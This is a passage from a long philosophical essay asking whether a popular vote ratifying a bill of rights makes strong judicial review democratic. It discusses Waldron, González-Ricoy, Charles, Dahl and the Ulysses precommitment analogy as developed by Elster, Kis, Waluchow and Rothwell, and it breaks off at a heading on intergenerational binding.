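González-Ricoy thinks Waldron is right about dictators but wrong to extend the argument to every constitutional right. He distinguishes a right's external features (how people adopted it) from its internal features (its content). He then divides rights by whether they are conceptually connected to the form of government. Political rights, such as free elections, a free press and freedom of speech, are part of what makes a government democratic. Non-political rights, such as the right not to be tortured or the right to use one's own language, have no such connection.

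He argues that political rights are democratic solely because of their content, whereas non-political rights are democratic mainly because of how people adopted them. If he is right, Waldron's reductio succeeds against the first group but not the second.

He supports this by considering what makes ordinary statements true. Someone who calls Belgium's electoral law democratic is probably thinking of its proportional representation, compulsory voting or open lists. How Belgium adopted the law is irrelevant. Japan is a clearer test, because the Allies largely imposed its 1947 constitution after the Second World War. That constitution forbids denying anyone the vote on grounds such as race, sex, education or income, and the electoral law based on it is democratic despite its origin.

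In 2002, Spain passed a law that made it possible to ban parties associated with terrorism. The law had large majorities in both chambers and strong public support, and its adoption was less controversial than its effects. The following year, the Supreme Court outlawed the Basque separatist party Batasuna. Critics said the ban in effect disenfranchised roughly 200,000 voters, while supporters said it protected Spanish democracy from its enemies. González-Ricoy does not take sides, but he points out that both camps argued mostly about what the law did, and that supporters did not rest their case on the size of the parliamentary majority.

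Italy's ban on nuclear energy is different because it is neither a part of democracy nor a precondition for it. A person who calls the ban democratic must therefore mostly mean that Italians chose it. They adopted it after a referendum in 1987 and confirmed it in another in 2011. To check this, we would look at the turnout, the quality of voters' information and the size of the majority. González-Ricoy uses the same reasoning to argue that Japan's ban on forced marriage is *not* democratic. It is in the same constitution as the right to vote, but he classes it as non-political, and the Allies imposed it.

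That last verdict sounds odd, and he admits some awkwardness. One objection is that "democratic" doesn't apply to such measures, just as "fast" applies to swimmers but not to weightlifters. He answers that people often use the word this way, and that it is better to make sense of the usage than to dismiss it. This answer seems too quick, because if "the ban is democratic" is shorthand for "Italians adopted the ban democratically", Waldron can agree with it. He never denied that people can adopt things democratically.

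A better point than the one about usage is that a vote for a right not to be tortured is not much like a vote for a dictator. The elected dictator is a good counterexample because dictatorship is a way of ruling, and a right not to be tortured isn't. Someone who objects to writing that right into a constitution needs a different argument.

The boundary between the two groups is less clear than the examples suggest. A woman whose family forces her to marry may be unable to act independently in politics, so the ban on forced marriage could be a precondition of democracy. González-Ricoy finds this plausible but does not settle the status of such rights. Some basic rights, such as protection against technological risks, seem non-political to him, so he resists the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that all basic rights are preconditions of a properly working political process.

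Waldron distrusts the boundary for another reason. He thinks the respect for people's moral judgement that grounds their right to vote also supports conclusions about personal freedom and perhaps about economic entitlements. So he rejects the idea that a democrat's concerns apply only to rights connected with the political process.

Even where the boundary is clear, this defence does not support the ruling in *Citizens United*, because González-Ricoy lists freedom of speech as a political right. It looks more useful for a ruling about abortion or privacy.

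González-Ricoy defines constitutional rights as rights in a hard-to-amend constitution that courts protect through judicial review, so he assesses the right and the court's power together. If we assess them separately, his concession about political arrangements seems to cover the court's power even where the right is non-political. He does not draw this inference, but it is hard to see how he can avoid it. A right to a clean environment may have nothing to do with the form of government, but a rule that gives judges the last word on what that right requires is a rule about who governs, as an electoral law is. By his own test, whether such a rule is democratic depends on its content, however large the majority that voted for it.

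If Italians had voted to appoint a commissioner for life with final authority over nuclear energy, the subject would be non-political and the referendum might have been excellent. It would still be odd to call the arrangement democratic on the ground that it covered only power stations. Judges differ from this commissioner in many ways. They give reasons, hear both sides and usually sit in groups. But these are all internal features, so they support a defence of the court's character, not its pedigree.

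González-Ricoy could reply that judicial review merely protects a right and gets its democratic status from that right. This reply works for something as specific as the Italian ban, but much less well if voters adopted a right to a healthy environment and left judges to decide whether reactors violate it, because the judges would then be choosing energy policy.

### When may a majority hand over its power?

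A defender of the court might now stop calling it democratic. The losing citizen wants to know whether she has good reason to accept how the court reached its decision, and a fair popular vote may give her one even if the court is not democratic.

Waldron argues that a legitimate vote to change the rules does not guarantee that decisions under the new rules will be legitimate. He makes the argument about an unspecified right, but the secret ballot can illustrate it. Suppose that a country has a secret ballot, that some citizens think no vote is legitimate without one, and that a majority votes to abolish it. The citizens who wanted to keep it cannot fault how that decision was made, since everybody voted in secret. But they have grounds to doubt every later decision, including a decision to bring the secret ballot back.

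Most people think that winning an election doesn't make a dictator democratic. Thomas Jefferson wrote that "an elective despotism was not the government we fought for". It is harder to explain what is wrong with an elected dictator without also condemning every court that has the last word. Charles (2013), in *The Proceduralist Case for Judicial Review*, a master's thesis at Duke University, tries to do this on terms that Waldron might accept. Charles writes for proceduralists, who think that a decision's legitimacy depends on whether people reached it fairly. They can't rest their case, as some other theorists can, on the claim that dictators make bad decisions and courts make good ones.

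Charles begins by contrasting a vote for a minimum-wage law with a vote to install a dictator. In both cases, the majority can defend the result to its opponents by pointing out that the vote was fair. But when the dictator later closes a newspaper, he cannot justify this to its editor by saying that majority voting is fair, because he has replaced majority voting. The original vote no longer gives the editor the usual kind of reason to obey. Charles concludes that a decision to hand over power needs more justification than an ordinary law does.

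He does not say that such decisions are always wrong. The political scientist Herbert McClosky argued in 1949 that majority rule cannot include a power to destroy majority rule, because a principle rules out its own negation. As a point of logic this is weak. People who sell a house use their rights as owners to stop being owners, and there is nothing incoherent in that. Charles asks instead what else must be true of the new procedure, and he gives three conditions:

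1. A procedure other than majority vote can properly decide the issues that the majority is handing over.
2. The new procedure is fair.
3. The new procedure suits those issues.

To illustrate the first condition, Charles borrows Dworkin's distinction between policy, which concerns the goals of the whole community, and principle, which concerns individual rights. He suggests that only majorities may settle policy, so a legislature could not give a board of experts final and irreversible authority over all environmental questions. On matters of principle, however, it may be inappropriate to give all preferences equal weight. Nobody would settle whether slavery is permissible by counting the votes of the slave-owners and the people they had enslaved. Charles does not insist on Dworkin's distinction, and he says we can't be sure that an issue meets the first condition until we have found a procedure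 that meets the other two.

For the second condition, Charles uses a case that Waldron and Dworkin had discussed, in which an overcrowded lifeboat will sink unless someone leaves it. Both think the passengers should not vote on whom to throw overboard. Waldron allows them to vote on a method of choosing, such as drawing straws, but thinks a majority vote on the victim should not be one of the options. Charles infers that a fair vote cannot make an unfair procedure fair. A passenger whom the others dislike could object to a vote on the victim even if she had taken part in the vote on the method.

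He adds the third condition because fairness is not enough. Tossing a coin is fair, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether a defendant committed murder, or how to treat a patient whose doctors disagree. In those cases we don't want to give the alternatives equal weight, as a coin does.

A dictator fails all three conditions. He takes over every issue, including those that only a majority should settle. Even if he is kind, his arbitrary will is unlikely to be a fair procedure, and no single person's will could suit all the different questions he would decide. Charles thinks an ideal constitutional court meets all three. It takes over only questions about a bill of rights. It treats the parties neutrally, without regard to who they are, and its openness, impartiality, deliberation and reliance on principle suit the questions it decides.

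A follower of Waldron could resist in several ways, most bluntly by saying that in a democracy only majority decision is both fair and suitable for disputes about rights, so nothing about rights ever meets the first condition. Charles expects this answer and quotes Lever, who thinks the procedural case against judicial review relies on "an exaggerated sense of the importance of voting". Lever may be right, but the two sides are then left with their original disagreement.

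The citizen's complaint is that the court's decision binds millions of people who had no vote in it. The court can't answer that complaint by being fair to the two parties in front of it, or by treating its own judges equally when they vote. A vote among any nine people would satisfy May's conditions.

The lifeboat example also supports Charles's argument less than he needs. In the remark Charles quotes, Waldron says that majority decision is unsuitable for picking the victim but suitable for choosing among general rules. Charles's first example of a legitimate transfer is an imaginary state that sets up a court to try crimes. A criminal trial resembles picking the victim, since it concerns one person's fate. But the 2002 Act on election spending was a general rule, and a judge who decides whether such a rule may stand is closer to choosing among general rules, which Waldron reserves for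 majorities.

The third condition also may not be procedural. One reason to value impartiality and careful reasoning in a judge is that they make correct decisions more likely. Charles denies that his criteria depend on outcomes. If they do, he is relying on the claim that courts decide questions of rights better, and Waldron finds the evidence for that claim inconclusive.

These objections do not defeat Charles's argument, which explains better than most why comparing a court to a dictator feels unfair. But the vote is the same in both cases, and the whole difference between them comes from the procedures the voters adopted. On Charles's account, a majority vote is necessary but never sufficient for a legitimate transfer of power.

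### Can the people take the power back?

Charles's conditions can be satisfied even if the people can never recover what they gave up. He calls such a transfer "delegation", meaning a grant of final authority that a simple majority cannot undo. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), used the word in its usual sense, which is nearly the opposite. In that sense, delegated power can return to those who gave it, unlike alienated power.

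For Dahl, a fully democratic process requires citizens to have final control of the political agenda, meaning control over which matters they decide democratically. They can leave interest rates to a central bank and medicines to a regulator, provided they can take those matters back. If they can't, they have given up part of their control over the agenda, even if they did so by a flawless vote.

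By this test, the Federal Reserve in Howard's example and British judges under the Human Rights Act hold delegated powers, because an ordinary statute could withdraw those powers. Charles exempts American regulatory agencies from his conditions for the same reason. Strong judicial review is closer to alienation, though how close depends on how hard the constitution is to amend.

A useful check is to compare the vote needed to grant a power with the vote needed to remove it. If the members of the co-operative gave Maria the power to set fees by a simple majority, and can remove it by a simple majority next year, they have lent it to her. But if their original vote also said that only three-quarters of the members could remove it, 60 per cent of them could vote to take the power back and fail, although 51 per cent had been enough to grant it. The original vote was equally fair in both cases,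 so we cannot judge from its fairness how much control the members kept.

A country could let its voters withdraw a court's power of strong review by the same sort of referendum that granted it, so strong review does not have to be the second kind of arrangement. This is probably the easiest version of the ratification reply to defend. It would not fully satisfy Waldron, since citizens would lack an equal say on each disputed right while the arrangement lasted, but it would be odd to compare such a court with a dictator.

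Over time, it can become hard to tell whether people have lent power or lost it. Charles, with the Weimar Republic in mind, considers the worry that a series of individually legitimate decisions might end in dictatorship. He tentatively answers that at least one step in any such series would have broken his conditions. This is reassuring only if people can recognise that step when they take it.

Dahl called judges who hold the last word on rights "quasi-guardians." Guardianship, an idea that goes back to Plato, is rule by people who are supposed to be specially qualified to govern. The judges are only "quasi" guardians because they have this authority over only some questions, inside a system that is otherwise democratic. That limit distinguishes them from a dictator, but like Plato's guardians, they decide because of their supposed qualifications, and citizens cannot outvote them.

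He worried that judges would have to make more policy if they protected a wider range of rights. This poses a difficulty for Charles, whose first condition depends on the court receiving a limited set of issues. A broad right to equality can affect schools, taxes, marriage and policing, all of which also involve the goals of the community as a whole. Voters who think they are giving the court a few questions of principle may also be giving it a good deal of policy to decide.

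### What the vote does confer

A vote for judicial review gives judges permission to exercise it. That permission is valuable because judges who merely announced that they had the last word would be in the position of Waldron's Queen, and citizens could complain of usurpation however good the rulings were. After a fair referendum, citizens can no longer make that complaint, and officials have a reason to set up the court even if they voted against it.

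The vote can also give citizens a reason to comply with the court's rulings. On Charles's definition, a legitimate decision creates an obligation that stronger reasons can defeat, which leaves room for civil disobedience. A citizen who lost the referendum has at least as much reason to accept the result as she would after losing any other fair vote. The citizens in the reductio whom the majority disenfranchised have little or no such reason, although the procedure was the same. So the vote's force depends on limits that the vote did not create. Within those limits, the vote may still matter somewhat. The legal scholar Richard Fallon, whom Charles quotes, thinks that democratic adoption can leave judicial review with "a continuing residue of democratic legitimacy" even where people reasonably disagree about rights, and he treats this as a matter of degree.

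A popular vote cannot make an institution democratic. The fourth premise of the ratification reply is false as it stands, because it would apply equally to a dictator whom citizens had chosen through an equal say. A defender can repair it by requiring that the chosen procedure be one that free and equal persons could accept, as Freeman would put it, or that it meet Charles's conditions, or that citizens be able to take the power back. Any of these would exclude the dictator, but each also needs an argument about the court that no referendum result can provide. Until someone makes that argument, a citizen who loses in court can respect the referendum and still object to the court, just as a member of the co-operative can pay Maria's fee and still say that the members ought to set it.

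## Is a ratified bill of rights like Ulysses tying himself to the mast?

People sometimes restrict their own later choices for good reasons, and nobody thinks they insult themselves by doing so. A defender of the ratification reply can try to describe a vote for judicial review in the same way. On this description, the citizens took a precaution, whereas voters who install a dictator hand themselves over to a ruler. A judge who strikes down a law is no more the citizens' master than a friend who refuses to give back their car keys after a party.

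### One person's precaution

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it and survive, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs to be released. He hears the song and begs, and the crew row on. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review essay on Waldron's book *Law and Disagreement*, mentions the more everyday case of a drinker who gives her car keys to a friend at the beginning of a party, with strict instructions not to return them.

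Both are examples of precommitment, a decision made now to restrict what one can decide or do later. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, used Ulysses as his main example of it in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of a later book, he lists what people may want protection from, including passion, changes in their preferences, and the tendency to plan one thing and then prefer another when the time comes. They can remove an option, as the drinker does, or make it slower or more expensive, as savers do with accounts that penalise early withdrawal. They can also keep themselves ignorant. Seneca wrote that Julius Caesar burned letters to his enemy Pompey so that he would not find out whom to be angry with.

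The philosopher János Kis, in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), explains why Ulysses keeps his autonomy when he is tied to the mast. Under the Sirens' spell, he would act on a desire that he rejects beforehand and would regret afterwards, so the ropes protect his *capacity* to run his own life. They also put him in the crew's hands, which could stop him from *exercising* that capacity. He still exercises it, because he has told the crew exactly what to do and they use no judgement of their own.

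Ulysses' precaution is easy to defend because he thinks clearly when he gives the order but not when he tries to cancel it, and because the order leaves the crew nothing to decide. Waldron argues that neither is true of a country with a bill of rights.

### From one person to a whole country

The comparison between people and countries is old. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster finds an early version in Spinoza, who noted that even the Persian kings, whom their subjects worshipped as gods, could not repeal a law once it was established. *Ulysses Rebound*, Christina Rothwell's (2025) doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, collects several later versions. In 1871, the US senator John Potter Stockton described constitutions as chains that men put on while sane so that they will not kill themselves in a frenzy. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote of Peter Sober binding Peter Drunk. Freeman's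 shared precommitment among equal citizens is a similar idea.

Elster himself tentatively suggested in 1979 that constitutions, and features of them such as periodic elections, could be seen as the electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness. If elections come every four years, voters in a bad mood in the second year can't bring down the government. Even then, he warned that the idea of a society binding "itself" was controversial.

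The comparison looks best for rights in a case like this. Suppose the citizens ratify a right to a fair trial in a quiet year. After a terrorist attack, a frightened legislature votes by a large majority to lock up suspects without one. The court strikes the law down, and a few years later most citizens are glad it did.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes makes a different argument, which does not assume that anyone panics. *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (Holmes, 1988) opens with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. Holmes asks how a nation whose laws rest on consent can let an old constitutional convention pre-empt later consent. He answers that some restrictions enable people to do things they otherwise could not. In a passage that Rothwell quotes, he compares constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which restrain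 speakers but also make speech possible.

People living in the same place can't decide anything together until they have some way of deciding. If the members of the housing co-operative haven't agreed on how to count votes, they can't set a fee, because whoever dislikes the result will say a different method would have been better. The same thing happens if they can reopen the method after every vote. Kis reads Holmes as concluding that constitution-makers must make the decision procedure hard to change so that later generations can cooperate.

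Waldron (1998), in *Precommitment and Disagreement*, replies that this is not precommitment. He distinguishes precommitment "properly so-called" from what he calls procedural pre-decision. Suppose the co-operative adopts the rule that a majority at the June meeting sets the fee. That is a pre-decision, because it tells members how to decide but lets them choose any fee. A rule that the fee may never exceed 500 dollars is a precommitment, like Ulysses' ropes, because its purpose is to stop members from later choosing a higher one.

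Strong judicial review resembles a rule about meetings in that it settles who decides disputes about rights, but people adopt it largely to stop legislatures from doing certain things. Holmes's argument supports having a settled procedure better than it supports limiting legislatures. A country needs some settled procedure, but "Parliament decides by majority vote" is one, and Britain can pass laws without a court that can strike them down.

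Someone might answer that rights such as free speech are among the rules that make democracy possible, so protecting them enables people to govern themselves. Rothwell treats this as one of the two standard replies to the democratic objection and finds it question-begging. People who want a strictly majoritarian democracy can agree that it needs some prior rules but still deny that a bill of rights with judicial review is among them.

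### A change of mind and a loose instruction

In *Law and Disagreement*, as Rothwell quotes him, Waldron says that anyone who believes the comparison to Ulysses "is an idiot". The two objections behind the remark are serious, though.

His first objection is that a later majority can disagree with an earlier one without being irrational. Imagine a country votes by 55 per cent to 45 to ratify a right to property, which most supporters understand to rule out rent control. Over the next ten years rents rise, people debate rent control at length, and 55 per cent come to think that moderate rent limits are compatible with any sensible right to property. The legislature passes such limits and the court strikes them down.

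Ulysses can say that he was his real self when he gave the order, not when he begged for release. It is harder to see whether the real people are the majority that ratified the bill of rights or the later majority that disagrees with it. Many of the same citizens belong to both, and they were as clear-headed the second time as the first and knew more. Kis, setting out Waldron's view, describes the difference as just a change in the distribution of opinions.

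A comparable case for one person would be a woman who, at twenty, asks her flatmate never to let her keep meat in the fridge. By thirty-five, she has reconsidered and no longer objects to eating meat. If the flatmate kept removing her meat, he would be enforcing her earlier opinion against her current one, and it would be odd for him to say he was protecting her autonomy.

Countries do sometimes panic, as in the case of the terrorist attack. But Waldron thinks panic passes quickly, so a power to delay legislation would deal with it, as it would with the passing mistakes that worried Hamilton.

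He also dislikes what the comparison implies about citizens. He thinks binding them in advance assumes that majorities will prey on minorities when they can, which is hard to reconcile with trusting the same people with rights.

Waldron's second objection is that judges are not like the crew. When the drinker tells her friend not to return the keys that night, he only has to keep them in his pocket. Suppose she had instead told him not to let her do anything unreasonable. He might then stop her from calling a former boyfriend, arguing with her boss or going home with a stranger. He might be right each time, but she would spend the evening subject to his judgement, and pointing out that she had asked him to do this would not answer her complaints.

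Most rights, such as a right against cruel punishment, are loose instructions, like the landlord's request for a fair rent. This looseness was already a difficulty for Hamilton, and it also weakens the comparison with Ulysses, who remained in charge while he was tied up because his orders were exact.

*Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* considers whether legal method could make loose instructions exact. Text and history leave too much open, as they did in *Citizens United*. Precedent constrains judges more, but Waldron does not discuss it. The review suggests he would say that a judge who follows precedent applies the opinions of earlier judges, so the legislature is still excluded.

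The two objections are harder to answer together because answering one strengthens the other. A country could meet the second by writing very precise rights, such as "the state may not execute anyone". But a precise right leaves no room for a later majority that has honestly changed its mind. If the drafters use broad words, judges can adapt the right as opinions change, but they then decide which changes to accept.

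### Elster changes his mind

Elster himself gave up most of the comparison. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits this change to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. He adds that even Ulysses restricted others as well as himself, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

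The story of Ulysses contains two kinds of restriction. He chose to be tied to the mast, but he also plugged his rowers' ears with wax, and they had no say. Politicians who write constitutions have plenty of opportunities to impose the second kind. A party that expects to lose the next election can entrench its favourite tax policy and call it a right. It gives up almost nothing, since the people it restricts are its opponents.

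A referendum removes part of this worry, since the voters who accept the restriction will also have to live under it. But the 45 per cent who voted against the right to property are still restricted by other people, however fair the vote.

Elster also doubted that a constitution can bind anyone at all. Ulysses cannot undo the knots, and the crew cannot hear him. A country has no outside crew to keep it bound, so its constitution works only while officials and citizens go along with it. Rothwell thinks this takes the ropes too literally. A constitution can't physically stop a president from closing a newspaper, but it makes the act a serious breach, and citizens and other governments will treat it as one. She seems right, though this makes a constitution more like a promise that people care about keeping than like a rope.

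Elster had claimed that the electorate used elections to protect itself from its own impulses, but in 2000 he wrote that "obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind". This is a historical point, so it would not apply to a country whose voters did choose judicial review for that reason. It does mean that a defender needs evidence of what voters were trying to do, and can't infer it from a restriction's later usefulness.

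### Kis's revised model

According to Kis, most people thought by 2009 that Waldron had settled the matter. Kis wanted to reopen it, partly because he thought international human rights courts needed a similar defence. He accepts that a country differs from Ulysses in both ways Waldron describes. He also accepts that citizens are mostly public-spirited, provided we assume the same of officials. But he denies that precommitment has to work as it does in the story.

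Kis first reduces the story to its structure. An agent, who may be one person or a group, has to coordinate decisions over time or among many people. Some difficulty makes bad decisions likely unless the agent accepts a restriction, so the agent authorises somebody else to apply one and keeps control over them. For Ulysses, the difficulty is that he will lose his mind, and he keeps control by giving exact orders. Kis argues that other difficulties and other forms of control can fill the same roles.

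He replaces sane and insane moments with better and worse procedures. One procedure can be more likely than another to produce correct decisions, even if everyone using them is perfectly rational. He calls this epistemic asymmetry.

Kis's main example is the choice between lawmaking by referendum and lawmaking by an elected assembly. Condorcet's jury theorem seems to favour referendums because they have the most voters. But the theorem applies only if each voter stays more likely to be right than wrong as the group grows. He doubts this, because becoming well informed takes time and a voter among millions has almost no chance of deciding the result, so it is rational for her to spend the time on something else.

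Her mistakes may not cancel out against other people's, because voters often err in the same direction on complicated questions. For instance, taxpayers who don't see everything they pay underestimate what public services cost, so they ask for more of them. Voters also misjudge the interests of people whose lives are unlike their own, and Kis thinks this affects moral questions such as gay marriage as well as technical ones.

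Legislators are in a better position than ordinary citizens to make good laws. They are paid for their time, receive expert advice and hold organised debates, and each of their votes has a realistic chance of affecting the result. They also have a motive to listen to small groups whose support could win them an election. Citizens who leave legislation to an assembly give up the power to enact some laws they would have chosen, but they can expect better laws, and this reason for delegating does not assume that they are mad.

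Kis replies that if disagreement and independent judgement rule out self-government, they rule it out under an elected legislature too. Representatives are a tiny part of the citizenry, and most citizens may disagree with a law that most representatives support. Representatives also use their own judgement rather than take exact orders. Rousseau accepted Kis's conclusion and thought that a people that lets representatives make its laws has put itself into servitude. Waldron doesn't accept it, so he can't claim that either disagreement or independent judgement rules out self-government when judges are involved.

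Kis treats the problem about representatives as a real one, as well as an objection to Waldron. He imagines a voting machine that occasionally, at random, reverses everyone's votes. The machine treats all voters alike, and no single vote would have changed the result anyway, but the voters would still rightly feel insulted, because they meant their votes to count for the side they chose. The machine violates positive response, one of May's conditions for majority decision. Something similar can happen in an ordinary election. A woman votes for a party because it promises a certain policy, but after the election its legislators honestly conclude that the policy is wrong and vote it down, so her vote has made the policy less likely.

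Kis argues that she still has some control because she can act after the event. Citizens don't give legislators orders in advance, but they can vote them out, and legislators know it. Between elections, demonstrations and newspapers remind them of it. In his view, this control replaces the exact orders that Ulysses gave and keeps representative government compatible with self-government.

Kis gives the court a similar role, but in his account the legislature accepts the restriction. His argument is ingenious because it doesn't depend on legislators being bad. Elections make legislators answer to voters who are less informed than they are. Suppose a party's members believe that a ban on headscarves in schools would wrong a religious minority. The ban is popular in a few districts that will decide the next election, and the members sincerely believe that their rivals would govern worse. They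 may decide, perhaps even rightly, to vote for the ban. A schoolgirl who wears a headscarf then has a complaint about the procedure as well as the law, because the legislature had a reason to get her rights wrong.

Judges who don't face election have no such reason. A person from a weak group can also bring her case to a court on her own, and the court has to hear her arguments in detail and answer them. Kis claims that a legislature subject to judicial review is less likely to mistreat minorities than a legislature alone, not that judges are wiser than legislators.

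| | Ulysses | Citizens with a legislature | Legislature with a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong without the restriction | He swims to his death | Voters decide hard questions with little information | Legislators give in to voters' mistakes about rights |
| Who applies the restriction | The crew | Elected representatives | Judges |
| How the restricted party keeps control | Exact orders | Voting representatives out | Amending the constitution |

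### Can amendment keep judges under control?

Citizens cannot vote the judges out, and Kis thinks that letting them do so would defeat the purpose. He relies instead on overruling to give citizens control. If enough people oppose a ruling for long enough, their representatives can change the constitutional provision behind it. He thinks this should be quite difficult, but not so difficult that a broad and lasting coalition has no chance.

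He also mentions a gentler method. After a court strikes down a law, an ordinary majority can pass a revised version that tries to meet the judges' concerns. The court may accept it or strike it down again, and the exchange can continue until one side persuades some members of the other, or until the critics gather enough support for an amendment.

Citizens' control of the court is the weakest part of the model. Thirteen states can block an amendment to the United States Constitution, so it is doubtful that American citizens control their Court well enough to meet Kis's own standard. His argument gives more support to strong judicial review in countries where the constitution is easier to amend.

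His comparison with representatives doesn't close this gap. It does succeed against Waldron's second objection, by showing that self-government can survive without exact orders. But legislators who ignore the voters may lose their seats at the next election by a simple majority, whereas judges keep theirs, and overruling them normally takes a much larger majority. Kis replies that judges need less control because they have less power, since they act only on complaints and review only existing laws. That is a reasonable point about a modest court, but it is less reassuring when the court rules on abortion, marriage and election spending.

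Judges may also face informal pressure. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* discusses the legal scholar William Eskridge's view that Waldron exaggerates the effect of judicial review because the US Supreme Court almost never resists a settled national majority. The review points out that if judges usually give in to public opinion, there is less reason to fear them, but also less reason to expect them to protect unpopular minorities.

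### Does Kis's argument need a popular vote?

Suppose that two countries have identical courts, legislatures and amendment rules, but only one of them put its constitution to a referendum. In Kis's model, both courts improve decisions about rights equally, and both peoples have the same power to overrule the courts. Kis would have to either judge the two arrangements equally compatible with self-government or explain what the vote adds, but he does not say in his article which he would do.

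Kis's wording suggests the same, since he says that the *framers* of a constitution have a reason to precommit the community to the more reliable procedure. He mentions authorisation and stresses that elected officials appoint the judges, but neither requires the citizens to have voted on judicial review. His account mainly retains the structure of precommitment, in which one body restricts another and the restricted body still has some means of reply.

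His argument about referendums makes adding a vote harder to defend. Choosing between strong review, weak review and none means comparing complicated institutions whose effects appear over decades, and he expects poorly informed voters to get that sort of question wrong. A referendum might still give judges permission to act, but on his view it would be poor evidence that a court with the last word protects rights better.

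A vote could help him in one situation, where two procedures are equally reliable. Neither would then be better for self-government, and a vote would be a fair way to choose between them. But Kis says that choosing between equally good procedures is only a pre-decision in Waldron's sense. So the vote has its clearest role where the argument from precommitment no longer applies.

His case therefore rests mostly on the quality of decisions, and partly on some continuing control. He himself says that whether judicial review gives better results is ultimately an empirical question, which researchers would have to test over long periods and in many countries. The argument thus returns to a question on which Waldron finds the evidence inconclusive.

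In a further reply, set out in the 2002 review, Waldron argues that people who disagree about rights also disagree about who reasons well about them. Some trust those who will have to live with the result, some trust scholars, and others think that academic cleverness distorts the issue. Telling people to choose the most reliable procedure therefore begs the question.

Kis can answer part of this. We can often judge a procedure without knowing the right result, as when we distrust a juror who has taken money from the defendant, whether or not the defendant is guilty. A legislator's fear of losing votes is a similar reason for distrust. But there are similar reasons to favor legislatures, some of them in Kis's own article. He thinks the need for votes also makes legislators listen to marginal groups, and he concedes that judges, who don't need votes, lack the benefits of accountability along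 with its drawbacks. It isn't obvious in advance whether the benefits or the drawbacks are larger.

### Doubting one's own judgement

The Canadian legal philosopher Wil Waluchow borrowed Waldron's insult for the subtitle of *Constitutions as Living Trees: An Idiot Defends* (2005). He argues there that the Ulysses metaphor holds considerable truth even though people disagree deeply about what rights require.

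Waluchow relies on what Rawls calls the burdens of judgment, the ordinary reasons why sensible people reach different conclusions, such as conflicting evidence, vague concepts and different experiences of life. His argument does not require a predatory majority or a fit of madness. Waldron uses these burdens to argue that no one's view of rights deserves special authority. Waluchow thinks they are also a reason for modesty. Citizens who know that they may judge badly in the rush of public life could welcome review by people who carry fewer of these burdens. They would be more like a writer who asks for an editor than a drinker who gives up her keys, and there would be nothing demeaning about it.

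This picture is attractive and, as Waluchow accepts, it fits the drinker's second, looser instruction better than the first. He compares constitutions to living trees, an image from a Canadian case of 1930, and thinks judges should develop rights one case at a time, as they develop the common law. He rejects interpretations that presuppose *fixed* precommitments. Courts in several Canadian provinces had recently held that a guarantee of equality entitled same-sex couples to marry. On his view, a court need not ask whether the people who adopted the guarantee would have agreed.

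A living tree constitution answers Waldron's first objection fairly well, because it allows the meaning of a right to change as people learn. But it does so by giving judges more to decide, which strengthens the second objection. Comparing judges to an editor is reassuring partly because a writer can ignore an editor's advice, whereas under strong review the judges have the final say. Waluchow notes that a country can have judicial review without this form of it, since Canada's legislatures can override many rulings. His argument from modesty seems to fit Canada's arrangement more easily than the American one.

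Modesty is also no guide to where we should look for help. Judges face burdens of judgment too, and when nine of them split five to four, at least four have probably got something wrong. The argument depends on the further claim that judges face fewer of these burdens than legislators do. That claim resembles Kis's claim about reliability and needs the same sort of evidence.

Popular ratification matters less in Waluchow's view than the Ulysses metaphor suggests. He cites with approval the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that old constitutions get no authority from their authors. Raz thinks they are valid because they are established in a country's practice, as long as they stay within moral limits and morality permits more than one form of government. On this view, ratification may explain how a constitution began, but it does not give judges their authority today.

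### Must a commitment be one's own choice?

Defenders and critics of the comparison mostly assume that a real commitment is one that people impose on themselves. When critics say that citizens never chose their constitution, defenders look for some sense in which they did. Rothwell rejects this assumption, which she calls the agent-dependent condition. She thinks that Elster took it over from his work on individuals without noticing that it is not part of the idea of commitment itself.

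In Rothwell's account, people have commitments for two kinds of reason. Natural commitments come from the way the world is, and social commitments come from human practices and concepts. A person can have either kind without having agreed to it. Following the grammar of one's first language is perhaps a simple case of a social commitment. A child who grows up among Dutch speakers never chose Dutch grammar, but if she ignores it when she speaks Dutch, she makes a mistake that other people will recognise. People do control how they deal with their commitments, in Rothwell's view, and can complete, break or undo them.

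Rothwell concludes that whether a constitution is democratic is irrelevant to whether it is a precommitment. If she is right, critics can't cite the lack of a popular vote as proof that a constitution doesn't commit the people, and defenders can't cite a popular vote as proof that it does. She also says that constitutions are not democratic, and that this is the point of having them.

This would make a referendum much less important than it is in the ratification reply. A bill of rights that a convention wrote in private could commit a people as fully as one that nine-tenths of them approved. A vote might be one way a social commitment begins, but it would have no special power to create one.

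Rothwell's conclusion is limited, because she allows that choice may still matter to whether a form of government is good or desirable. Waldron's losing citizen is asking about something close to this. That citizen can accept that her country has a commitment to judicial review and still ask why those judges should decide. Rothwell also calls a choice "legitimate" when it fits a person's existing aims and commitments, and she says the word implies no moral approval. A court could be legitimate in that sense without giving a citizen who rejects its ruling any reason to accept how the court reached it.

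Choice also seems to make a moral difference, however we define "commitment". If pirates had tied Ulysses to the mast before the ship reached the sirens, he would have been bound just as tightly, heard the same song and survived, but he would have had a complaint against the pirates that he did not have against his crew. A fair referendum can remove some of the corresponding complaint against a court, at least for citizens who voted yes and still have a realistic way to change their minds.

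## Can one generation's vote bind the next?

A citizen who was eight at the time of a referendum did not vote in it, so she isn't contradicting her own vote if she objects to the court it approved. If she loses a case there at forty, defenders of the ratification reply can tell her that the people chose this court, and she can answer that other people chose it. The reply's fifth premise is that the choice has the same force for her as for those who made it. Two founders of the United States were already arguing about that in the first year of its government.

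### Jefferson's nineteen years

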